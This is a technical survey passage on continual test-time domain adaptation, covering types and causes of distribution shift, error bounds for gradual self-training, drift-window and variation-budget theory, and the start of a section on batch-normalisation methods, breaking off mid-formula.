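# Continual Domain Adaptation under Natural, Experimental and Adversarial Distribution Shift

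## What changes, what causes it, and what the model can see

In domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled examples in one setting, the source, and then makes predictions in another, the target, where the data are different and labels are scarce or missing. In the classical version of the problem, the target does not change. In continual domain adaptation, the inputs arrive as a stream that keeps changing, and the model updates itself along the way, usually without feedback on whether its predictions were right.

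The usual example is a road-scene classifier, a network that assigns each pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Its developers train it on pictures from clear days, but the car that uses it also drives in fog, at night and in snow. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 pictures from Swiss roads, about a thousand each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, each paired with a clear-weather picture of roughly the same view. The road and the houses are in the same place in both pictures, so their correct labels are the same, but the pixels look quite different. People also struggle to recognize some regions of the bad-weather images, so the annotators consulted the clear picture and the surrounding video to label them.

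The source model is the trained model before any adaptation. The frozen model is the source model run without updates, and an adaptation method has to beat this baseline to be worth using.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label, and $P_t(x, y)$ the joint probability distribution that produces such pairs at time $t$. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution of this kind, so clear days make up one domain and foggy days another. For Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, drift has occurred between two times whenever the joint distributions at those times differ. That covers every possible change, which makes it a safe definition and not a very informative one. To say more, factor the distribution in either of two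 ways:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y)$$

Here $P_t(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, $P_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the input, $P_t(y)$ is the frequency of each class, and $P_t(x \mid y)$ describes how inputs vary within a class.

Covariate shift is a change in $P_t(x)$ while $P_t(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Fog is the standard example, since it changes how the inputs look but not their correct labels. Label shift is a change in $P_t(y)$ while $P_t(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A car that leaves the motorway for a city centre meets many more pedestrians and bicycles, but they look much the same as before. Concept shift is a change in $P_t(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and label. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax reform, after which a taxpayer with exactly the same attributes may no longer count as compliant. *Continual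 Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example in which the same surface features indicate "safe" in the dry and "unsafe" in the wet.

These kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose a vague upright shape appears for 60% of pedestrians and 20% of roadside posts. Where pedestrians and posts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $0.6/(0.6+0.2)$, or 75%, that such a shape is a pedestrian. On a country road with nine posts to every pedestrian, the probability is $0.06/(0.06+0.18)$, or 25%. Pedestrians and posts look the same as before, so this is label shift, but $P_t(y \mid x)$ has also changed, and the best guess is now a post. Webb and colleagues note that the parts of the distribution are linked in this way, and they use "pure" only for cases where $P_t(x)$ or $P_t(y \mid x)$ changes alone.

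The same fog can be described as a change in $P(x)$ or in $P(x \mid y)$, depending on how the joint distribution is factorised. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ as convenient for predicting effects from causes, and $P(y)P(x \mid y)$ for predicting causes from effects. A pedestrian causes the pixels, so by this rule a road classifier fits the second form, and fog changes how pedestrians look, $P_t(x \mid y)$. Maharana and colleagues call this conditional shift. Webb and colleagues doubt that the causal test is worth insisting on, since real tasks tend to mix the two directions and many learners use only the correlation.

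Dense fog may also never have appeared in the training data. In that case, the source data provide no evidence that $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged for foggy images. People who claim it is unchanged usually mean that the scene determines the correct label and the weather does not alter the scene. This assumption is reasonable for fog, but the stream of images does not confirm it.

Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, attributes the popularity of covariate shift and label shift as assumptions to their intuitive appeal and computational ease, and notes the criticism that neither alone suffices for common adaptation tasks. Factorizable joint shift, the subject of that paper, allows both at once. Maharana and colleagues report that work on continual test-time adaptation deals predominantly with covariate shift and mostly assumes that no new classes appear. Yet under the assumptions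 of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a model that has only the data cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

The same term can refer to different shifts in different papers. In the literature on data streams, "concept drift" means any change in the joint distribution, including covariate shift. "Prior probability shift" means label shift in Tasche's field, but Webb and colleagues list it among the names for a change in $P(y \mid x)$.

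### How fast it changes

Change is gradual when each distribution is close to the one before it, which requires a measure of distance $D$ and a bound:

$$D(P_t, P_{t+1}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

Change is abrupt when the stream makes a jump too large for guarantees that rely on a bound on the size of each change. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022), which set out the continual version of the problem, gives the example of a camera that is suddenly overexposed when a car leaves a tunnel. Fog that thickens over an hour is a gradual change if the camera samples often enough. Change is recurring when an earlier distribution comes back, as when winter returns.

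Whether a shift counts as gradual can depend on how the distance between distributions is measured. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) separates "incremental" drift, in which the stream passes through intermediate stages, from "gradual" drift, in which old and new conditions alternate and the new one slowly takes over. Thickening fog is incremental. If someone instead adds dense-fog images to a stream of clear ones, making up 1% of the stream on the first day, 2% on the second and 3% on the third, thin fog never appears. Each daily step is small if distance is the average amount by which images must change to turn one day's distribution into the next. But if distance is the largest change any image must undergo, the first step is already about as large as the full change from clear to dense fog. A theorem about gradual change may therefore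 cover this stream under one distance and exclude it under the other.

Webb and colleagues also distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between its start and its end, from its path length, which is the total distance travelled in between. Over an idealised year of seasons, the magnitude is zero but the path is long. A frozen model performs as well at the end of the year as it did at the start, but an adapting model has been updating throughout, and its weights may not return to their starting values.

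### What the learner has to work with

Settings differ in whether the learner has source data, target labels, notice that the domain has changed, and repeated passes over the same data. In ordinary unsupervised domain adaptation, as *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes it, the learner trains offline on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, over several passes. Source-free adaptation removes the source data, often for privacy, but the learner can still use the whole target set before making predictions. Test-time adaptation updates the model during deployment. *Tent* (2020) proposes a "fully test-time" form, in which the learner has only the trained model and the unlabelled inputs it must make predictions for. Continual test-time adaptation keeps those restrictions and lets the target change without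 notice.

| Setting | Source data during adaptation | Target labels | Target distribution | Notice of a change | Passes over target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain adaptation | Yes | No | Fixed | Not needed | Several |
| Source-free adaptation | No | No | Fixed | Not needed | Several |
| Test-time adaptation | No | No | Fixed in the basic form | Not needed | One |
| Continual test-time adaptation | No | No | Keeps changing | No | One |
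| Supervised continual learning | Some stored earlier data | Yes | Changes from task to task | Often | Several; one if online |

The boundaries between these names are loose. Liang and colleagues treat source-free adaptation as a branch of test-time adaptation, and some papers use the two names interchangeably. The practical difference is whether the model can finish adapting before it has to predict. The protocol of Wang and colleagues doesn't allow this. At each step, the model receives a batch, predicts on it, and adapts its weights for later inputs. Its score is the accuracy of those predictions as they were made, so errors made before a method adapts to fog still count, even if it later adapts perfectly.

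The classes in a stream can be skewed even when the domain is fixed. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) sorts test-time settings by whether the target distribution drifts and whether the classes within each batch are skewed. Consecutive frames from one car's camera are a source of skew, since a minute in a traffic jam yields almost nothing but cars. A model that treats this minute as representative of the whole city will adapt to the wrong mix of classes.

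A deployed model without labels has access to its weights, the current inputs, and its own predictions with their confidence, but not to its accuracy. Methods in stream learning, an older field that studies models updated one example at a time, often detect drift by watching for a rise in the error rate, as Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues describe in *Survey on Online Streaming Continual Learning*. This requires labels, but a detector without them can still compare recent inputs with older ones. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, point out that such detectors react to any change in the inputs, including changes that don't harm the classifier.

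Most methods therefore use the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. A pseudo-label is a prediction treated as the correct label. In the simplest case, it is the class with the highest predicted probability, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_y p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. Self-training means updating the model on its pseudo-labels. The technique comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few inputs have true labels and many have none, and it works less well when the domain changes. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, warns that the model's confidence can be biased towards the source domain, which makes it a poor basis for choosing which pseudo-labels to trust.

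Error accumulation occurs when wrong pseudo-labels produce worse weights, which produce more wrong pseudo-labels. If the classifier mistakes a grey car in fog for road and then trains on that answer, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake when the fog thickens. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes the underlying problem, overfitting to a network's own incorrect predictions, as confirmation bias. One remedy in the paper is to include a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every training batch, but continual test-time adaptation has no labelled examples.

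Forgetting is the loss of earlier competence as new updates overwrite it. In supervised continual learning, the concern is performance on earlier training tasks. Maharana and colleagues explain that the main concern in continual test-time adaptation is the general competence the source model had before deployment. Forgetting and error accumulation often occur together, but they are separate failures. A model given a correct label for every snowy image in January could still lose some of its skill on clear roads, and a model that receives only foggy images can accumulate errors on them.

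### What the next distribution depends on

Sorting shifts by the factor that changed leaves out why it changed. For a model that updates itself, the most important causal question is whether the next distribution, $P_{t+1}$, depends on the model. We can usually answer this by asking whether the later data would have been different if we had deployed a different model and held everything else fixed.

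Natural drift does not depend on the model. Fog forms regardless of the software in the car. A new camera also changes the data independently of the model, as does an ageing population, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives as an example of change that no model caused. Natural drift can be severe and sudden, as in some financial crises.

In experimental shift the data also don't depend on the model, because a researcher fixed the sequence before the model ran. The researcher normally changes the inputs in a way that keeps the labels valid. A photograph of a bus with added noise is still a photograph of a bus, so the old label can still be used to score the new prediction. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction between "natural" shifts, made up of unmodified images, and "synthetic"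 ones, in which someone has modified images to test robustness. But an experimenter can also shape a test by choosing which unmodified images to include. The road images of Sakaridis and colleagues show real fog, but the team recorded one adverse condition at a time and kept only the stretches where it was intense, to make the shift as large as possible. Ordinary conditions can be milder and mixed, such as drizzle at dusk.

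Adversarial drift does depend on the model, and it runs against it. Sethi and Kantardzic list what separates it from ordinary drift: only the malicious class changes, the change is a function of the deployed classifier, and its purpose is to subvert that classifier. The point about a malicious class suits spam and network intrusion better than road scenes. The dependence and the purpose carry over anywhere. An idealised opponent would choose, from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of distributions within reach, the one on which the current model does worst:

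$$P_{t+1} \in \arg\max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(x, y;\, \theta_t)]$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's current weights and $\ell$ for its loss, a measure of error. Real opponents know less than this and have to probe. Still, if the developers swap the model, a competent opponent swaps the attack.

Performative shift also depends on the model, but it can occur without an opponent. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with weights $\theta$, so $P_{t+1} = \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. The road classifier could similarly change the data it receives. If a fleet's routing software avoids streets that the classifier marks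 as impassable, the fleet stops collecting images of those streets, including the ones marked wrongly.

Adversarial drift can mathematically resemble a special case of performative shift, and the framework of Perdomo and colleagues includes strategic classification, in which people alter their own features to get a better decision. But the framework assumes that $\mathcal{D}$ itself stays fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times yields the same data. This assumption is plausible for the bank but doubtful for an opponent who probes the model between deployments and learns from the results.

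Real streams mix these causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture down for the case of performative effects and outside change:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

In this formula, $P_t$ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is its weight. The model determines the whole distribution at $\alpha_t = 0$ and none of it at $\alpha_t = 1$. Natural and adversarial shift can also mix in security systems. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes attackers who inject samples into a stream that is also drifting on its own, and so mislead the mechanism meant to track the real drift. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets that Taori and colleagues used, has features of all three kinds of shift. Its images are ordinary photographs from the web, but experimenters selected the ones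 that one particular network misclassified, which is the criterion an adversary would use. Unlike an adversary, the finished set does not respond to the models later tested on it.

Many papers call change "endogenous" if the deployed model causes it and "exogenous" otherwise. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) instead calls change exogenous if it affects the root variables of a causal graph and endogenous if it affects the mechanisms that link variables within the graph. A new tax law would be endogenous in that paper but exogenous for Lee and Zrnic, who use the first definition.

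The kind of shift does not reveal its cause. Covariate shift can come from weather, a researcher's noise generator, an attacker or the model's own influence, and the source cannot be identified from a batch of unlabelled images. The cause does affect how to interpret a comparison with the frozen model. Under natural drift and experimental shift, the frozen and adapting models can run on the same stream, and the difference in their accuracy is the value of adapting. Under adversarial drift and performative shift, each model affects the data it receives, so the two face different streams, and every weight update can change the data that arrive next.

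## What can be guaranteed when inputs change gradually

If each distribution is close to the one before it, a model may be able to follow the change by labelling its own training data. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the first informative limit on the error of such a model. They consider a sequence of domains $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_T$, in which the source $P_0$ has labels and each later domain supplies $n$ unlabelled inputs. Their algorithm, gradual self-training, works through the sequence in order:

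1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Use this classifier to assign pseudo-labels to the inputs from the next domain.
3. Train a new classifier on those inputs and pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new classifier and the following domain, up to the target $P_T$.

A classifier trained on clear days may mislabel most of a dense-fog image but label nearly all of a hazy one correctly. After training on its own labels for haze, it is more likely to label thin fog correctly, and it can then repeat the process on denser fog. This setting is easier than continual test-time adaptation because the inputs arrive sorted into domains and the model can finish training on each domain before the next one arrives.

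### How errors can multiply

The main theorem covers two-class linear classifiers, which compute a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predict the class from its sign. The weight vector $w$ has length at most $R$, so moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $Rd$. An input with a score of at least 1 on the correct side therefore lies at least $1/R$, the margin, from the decision boundary. Error is measured by the ramp loss, $L_r$, which is 0 for correct inputs outside the margin, between 0 and 1 for correct inputs inside it, and 1 for inputs on the wrong side.

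Kumar and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Separation: in every domain, some classifier of this kind has a ramp loss of at most $\alpha^*$. It can be a different classifier each time, so the correct boundary may move.
- No label shift: the class frequencies stay the same.
- Bounded data: the average squared length of the inputs is at most $B^2$.
- Gradual shift: within each class, one can match the inputs of one domain to those of the next so that no input moves further than $\rho$, and $\rho < 1/R$.

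Suppose the data move from $P$ to $Q$, and self-training turns the classifier $\theta$ into $\theta'$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_r(\theta', Q) \le \beta\,L_r(\theta, P) + \alpha^* + s, \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

The term $s = \big(4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}\big)/\sqrt{n}$ is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The first term does not shrink, and its multiplier $\beta$ applies again at every step. If an input is on the wrong side after moving by $\rho$, it started with a score of at most $\rho R$ on the correct side, so it already contributed at least $1-\rho R$ to the old loss. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most $L_r(\theta,P)/(1-\rho R)$. The factor of 2 in $\beta$ arises because wrong pseudo-labels make the best classifier for the new domain look worse during training and also make the classifier that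 training selects look better than it is.

The product $\rho R$ is the fraction of the margin that an input can cross in one step. At $\rho R = 0.5$, $\beta$ is 4, and five steps can multiply the loss by $4^5 = 1{,}024$. A source loss of 0.1% then puts the bound above 1, the maximum ramp loss. (The published bound for $T$ steps uses $\beta^{T+1}$, which includes another factor of 4 and also covers the added terms.) At $\rho R = 1$, an input can cross the whole margin in one step, the denominator is zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

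No proof can remove the exponential growth under these assumptions. Kumar and colleagues construct sequences in which a classifier with initial loss $\alpha_0 \le 1/4$ has a loss of at least $\min(0.5,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^T\alpha_0)$ after $2T$ steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Starting from 1%, the loss can reach 50% in 14 steps. This lower bound doubles every two steps, which is slower than the upper bound allows but still exponential. Even when the distribution does not change, one round of self-training can double the loss, while the frozen model's loss stays the same.

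Adapting is useful because the frozen model can do much worse. In another construction from the same paper, the source model has zero loss on $P_0$ but misclassifies every input from $P_2$, two permitted steps later. Self-training directly on $P_2$ doesn't help, because the pseudo-labels are all wrong but perfectly consistent. Gradual self-training, which adapts to $P_1$ first, keeps the loss at zero if the classes are separable and unlabelled data are unlimited.

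The experiments show the same ordering. One dataset was synthetic, with Gaussian classes whose means and spreads changed over time. Another consisted of handwritten digits, with source images rotated by 0–5 degrees and target images by 55–60. The third was a set of American high-school yearbook portraits to classify by gender, with 2,000 images from 1905–1935 as the source, 14,000 from the following decades in between, and 2,000 from 1969–1973 as the target. The figures are accuracy on the target domain, in per cent:

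| Method | Gaussian data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The portraits are the only case of natural drift here. The gain over the frozen model was 8.5 points on the portraits, compared with 56 points on the digits.

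The theory doesn't really explain these successes. A further test rotated the digits in twenty steps of 3 degrees. Since $\beta$ is at least 2, the bound grows by a factor of at least a million over twenty steps, yet the method reached 93.1% accuracy with 2,000 images per step. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, which were the classifiers in the image experiments.

The theory correctly predicted that hard labels and regularisation both matter. If the new classifier trains on the old one's probabilities (soft labels) instead of hard labels, the old classifier is already an optimal solution, so training need not change it. Without regularisation, which in the theory limits the size of the weights, a scaled-up copy of the old classifier is also optimal. In one comparison on rotated digits, the full method reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 44.1% with soft labels and 45.8% without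 regularisation, which in these networks meant dropout and batch normalisation. More data did not make up for the missing regularisation.

The choice of distance also matters. Kumar and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with intermediate domains that mixed barely rotated and strongly rotated images, raising the share of strongly rotated images by 5 percentage points at a time. The stream that gains 1% of dense-fog images a day changes in the same way. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, hardly better than ignoring the intermediate domains.

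### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

In practice, a moderately large number of intermediate domains tends to help, which is hard to square with a bound that explodes as the number grows. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced it with one that is linear in $T$. For fully connected neural networks with $L$ layers and limited sensitivity to their inputs, it states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

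$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) - \varepsilon_0(h_0) \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(T\Big(\Delta + \frac{1+k}{\sqrt n}\Big) + \frac{1 + k + (\log nT)^{(3L-2)/2}}{\sqrt{nT}}\right), \qquad k = \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$$

Here $h_t$ is the classifier after step $t$, $\varepsilon_t(h)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$ in domain $t$, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between consecutive domains, so $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path from source to target.

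The result makes weaker assumptions than the earlier one. It allows any loss that changes smoothly with the prediction, whereas Kumar and colleagues needed the ramp loss. It also works with any Wasserstein distance $W_p$, which measures how far one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into another. The earlier theorem used $W_\infty$, which depends on the single input that moves furthest, so a few outliers could ruin the guarantee. Each step no longer has to stay within the margin. Because the distance covers inputs and labels together, a change in class frequencies lengthens the path instead of violating an assumption.

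The bound on the loss no longer grows exponentially because each step adds to it instead of multiplying it. When the distribution moves from $\nu$ to $\mu$ and the classifier is updated from $h$ to $\hat h$, the new loss $\varepsilon_\mu(\hat h)$ is at most the old loss $\varepsilon_\nu(h)$ plus terms for the distance moved and the finite sample. If every step adds at most 0.02, five steps add at most 0.1.

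The bound also implies a best number of steps. With more domains, the sampling error $T/\sqrt n$ accumulates, but the method sees more data in total, so $1/\sqrt{nT}$ falls. If $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest average step allowed, Wang, Li and Zhao derive

$$T^* = \max\left\{\frac{W_p(\mu_0,\mu_T)}{\Delta_{\max}},\ \widetilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\Big(\frac{1}{1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt n}\Big)^{2/3}\right)\right\}$$

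where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_T$ are the source and target distributions. Apart from hidden constants and logarithms, the second expression never exceeds 1. So the practical advice is mostly to take the fewest steps that reach the target without exceeding the allowed step size. In their experiments on four datasets, target error did first fall and then rise as the number of domains grew, but the formula is too coarse to predict where the turning point lies.

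There is a catch, which is that the frozen model gets much the same guarantee. The proof starts from a lemma that holds for any single classifier: its losses in two domains differ by at most a constant $C$ times the distance between them. Applied to the frozen model, this gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h_0) \le \varepsilon_0(h_0) + C\,W_p(\mu_0, \mu_T)$$

The direct distance $W_p(\mu_0,\mu_T)$ never exceeds the path length $T\Delta$, and the frozen model incurs no sampling error along the way. After the idealised year of seasons, only the bound for self-training has grown. If the frozen model fails completely, the path must be so long that the new bound guarantees little for self-training either. The analysis also assumes that the new classifier trains on the old one's outputs, and it treats hard labels as a small modification of the loss. Kumar and colleagues had already shown that training on soft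 outputs may leave the model unchanged. The theorem is better read as a limit on the harm self-training can do than as a proof that it helps.

### When errors stop accumulating

Proving a benefit requires stronger assumptions about the data. Kumar and colleagues proved one for two classes with round Gaussian distributions whose means move slowly and never come too close together. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the best classifier near the old one is optimal for the new domain at every step. They did not prove that ordinary self-training finds this classifier.

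*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi et al., 2024) gives more general conditions under which errors die away. Its method assumes that every domain belongs to a known family of distributions, such as those with a clear gap between the classes. At each step, it trains on the distribution in that family with the highest loss within a certain distance of the current pseudo-labelled data. It increases this distance when the previous loss was high.

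Let $g(\eta)$ be a bound on the error of the best classifier against the worst such distribution within distance $\eta$. If consecutive domains are at most $\eta$ apart and $e_t$ is the error bound after step $t$, then

$$e_{t+1} = g(2\lambda e_t + \eta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that the distance gives to a changed label. Suppose that $g(\eta) \le \eta/(3\lambda) + \alpha$ for some constant $\alpha$. Substituting gives $e_{t+1} \le \tfrac{2}{3}e_t + \eta/(3\lambda) + \alpha$. Each step keeps only two-thirds of the old error, and the total stays below $3(\alpha + \eta/(3\lambda))$ however long the sequence runs. If $g$ rises more steeply than $1/(2\lambda)$, each step magnifies the old error and the bound grows exponentially again.

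For Gaussian classes with spread $\sigma$ and means at least $a$ from their midpoint, the error stays below $e^{-a^2/(18\sigma^2)}$ for any number of steps, as long as each step is at most $a/3$. With $a = 9\sigma$, this bound is about 1.1%. But the Gaussian assumption must be built into the learner. When Saberi and colleagues drop it, the exponential growth returns. It is unclear what family of distributions could take the place of the Gaussians for road scenes.

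### Filling in missing domains

Real streams often skip the intermediate stages. Since the bound of Wang, Li and Zhao grows with the length of the path, a natural idea is to construct the missing domains along the shortest path. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called GOAT, which passes the inputs of two neighbouring domains through the first layers of the network and finds the matching between the resulting features that moves them least overall, a problem known as optimal transport. It then creates artificial domains by placing points between matched features, and runs gradual self-training through them.

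The method assumes that the relation between features and labels is the same in all domains. The space in which it interpolates also matters, because linear interpolation between the pixels of an upright digit and a rotated one does not produce a half-rotated digit. Interpolating features comes closer to a rotation, but not close enough when the gap between domains is large.

On digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, with four real intermediate domains, adding three generated domains in each gap raised accuracy from 75.5% to 86.4%. With no real intermediate domains, adding generated ones lowered accuracy from 50.3% to between 47.2% and 48.5%. When the shift added a constant to every pixel, which moves the inputs in a straight line, four generated domains alone raised accuracy from 40.5% to 79.1%. On the yearbook portraits, gains were mostly one or two percentage points. So generated domains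 help most when the interpolation resembles the real change, and a few real intermediate samples are the best way to ensure that it does.

According to *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), work on gradual domain adaptation has since taken two main directions, improving the intermediate domains and making adaptation across them more robust. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the intermediate domains. Earlier generators estimated the target's probability density, which is difficult from samples alone, and a poor estimate puts generated points where real data are rare. The 2026 method instead learns the transport directly from the samples. The paper keeps the usual assumptions and does not examine when they hold in practice. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for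 Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) learns a continuous flow between domains, but it also assumes that they lie in order along a gradual path.

None of this helps a deployed model when the distribution jumps. The generator needs a sample from the new distribution before it can build a path to it, and by then the model has already had to make predictions on that distribution. Maharana and colleagues see no assurance that pseudo-labels remain reliable under severe shifts.

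### How much of the past to keep when labels arrive

If the correct label arrives after each prediction, the learner can discard its old mistakes along with its old data. The main decision is how much data to keep. A short window of recent examples gives a noisy estimate, and a long one includes examples from distributions that no longer apply. With one labelled example per step, a window of $w$ examples and a drift of at most $\Delta$ per step, the error is roughly

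$$w^{-1/2} + w\Delta$$

leaving out constants and the complexity of the classifier. For $\Delta = 0.0005$:

| Window $w$ | Sampling error $w^{-1/2}$ | Drift error $w\Delta$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | about 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The best window is 100. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to 25 and the error would double to 0.30. The formula does not depend on the number of steps since training began.

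This theory is much older than gradual self-training. Helmbold and Long began it in 1991, and Bartlett followed in 1992. By 1998, Long had shown that a learner can achieve an error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$ above that of the best available classifier, where $\nu$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. No method can improve on this rate in general, but the rate improves to $(\nu\Delta)^{1/2}$ if some classifier in the class labels every round perfectly.

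In this work, $\Delta$ usually bounds the total variation distance, which is roughly the share of the data that has been replaced. A stream in which dense-fog images replace another 1% of the data each day is therefore gradual by this measure, and a learner can adapt to it if the new images are labeled. On the matching stream of rotated digits, self-training, which has no labels for the new images, reached 33.5% accuracy.

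The classical methods choose the window in advance from a known drift rate, which is unknown in practice. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes this requirement. Its algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window, stopping when the next doubling would change any classifier's error rate by more than sampling noise could explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a nearly matching lower bound.

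The adaptive window can also do better than a learner that knows $\Delta$. In one example, the stream changes by $\Delta$ at every step but only alternates between two distributions, so no past distribution is ever further than $\Delta$ from the current one. A fixed rule discards old data needlessly and guarantees an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, while the adaptive window keeps all the data and its error approaches $\Delta$. However, the check needs labels and can require a lot of computation.

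*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how limits on computing time affect the error of linear classifiers with a margin when each label may be flipped with some probability below one half. With unlimited computing time, the excess error scales as $\Delta^{1/2}$. The paper's efficient algorithm achieves $\Delta^{1/3}$, and Ma, Cao and colleagues give formal evidence that no efficient algorithm can scale better. At $\Delta = 10^{-6}$, these rates give errors of 0.001 and 0.01, before constants.

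### Budgets that count jumps and small steps alike

A limit on every single step rules out tunnels, overexposed cameras and sudden snow. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the total change instead. Let $f_t(\theta)$ be the expected cost at time $t$ of using weights $\theta$. Their variation budget $V_T$ is a cap on the sum of all changes in this function:

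$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \sup_{\theta}\,|f_t(\theta) - f_{t-1}(\theta)| \le V_T$$

One jump of size 1 uses as much of the budget $V_T$ as 10,000 changes of 0.0001. Performance is measured by dynamic regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss from using the best weights at each step. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses and noisy gradient estimates, the best achievable regret over $T$ steps is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With $V_T = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, that is about 0.046 per step, ignoring constant factors.

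Running an ordinary online learning algorithm and restarting it every $m$ steps achieves this rate. Learning afresh adds about $\sqrt m$ to the regret in each stretch. Restarting also limits how long old information affects the algorithm, so drift adds at most $2mV_T$ over all $T$ steps. The regret per step is therefore about $m^{-1/2} + 2mV_T/T$, which is the window trade-off again, with $V_T/T$ as the average drift. Restarting can bring the regret per step to zero if the budget grows more slowly than $T$, even against an opponent who picks each loss function after seeing the learner's past choices but stays within the budget. No method can do this if the budget grows in proportion to $T$.

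Later work defined the budget differently. Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures*, use a measure that gives less weight to changes confined to short periods or to a small part of the cost functions' domain. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to nonconvex problems with a budget for changes in the gradient, which again allows either rare regime shifts or small changes in every period.

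A simple example shows why self-training can't use such a budget. Suppose two clusters of points, one for each class, sit on opposite sides of a circle, with a line through the centre separating them. If the clusters rotate by 120 degrees in twelve steps of 10, the old line labels every point correctly at each step, and self-training turns the line to follow. If they rotate by 120 degrees at once, each cluster lands on the other's side of the line. The old line then gives every point the wrong label, and because the wrong labels are perfectly consistent, training on them reinforces the mistake. Yet the single jump covers a shorter straight-line distance, 1.73 times the radius against 2.09 for the twelve small steps, so any budget that adds up distances would rate it as the milder change.

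A learner with labels would also get every point wrong just after the jump, but the labels would show the errors, and the next restart would correct them. The procedure of Besbes and colleagues depends on this kind of feedback, which may be noisy but on average equals the true cost or the true gradient, so the noise cancels out as observations accumulate. Errors in pseudo-labels do not cancel out, because the model that produces them also trains on them.

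## How a deployed model adapts without labels

Gradual self-training trains a new model for each domain. A deployed road classifier can't do this because there is usually time for only one gradient step per batch. Methods for this setting therefore make small changes to the source model, and much of their design is meant to limit the damage when those changes are wrong. Most of the basic ideas appeared between 2020 and 2023. Newer methods apply them to other parts of the network or add stronger safeguards.

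### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The cheapest method needs no gradient at all. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (one of the features that a layer computes across an image). If $g$ is the channel's value, the layer outputs

$$\hat g = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

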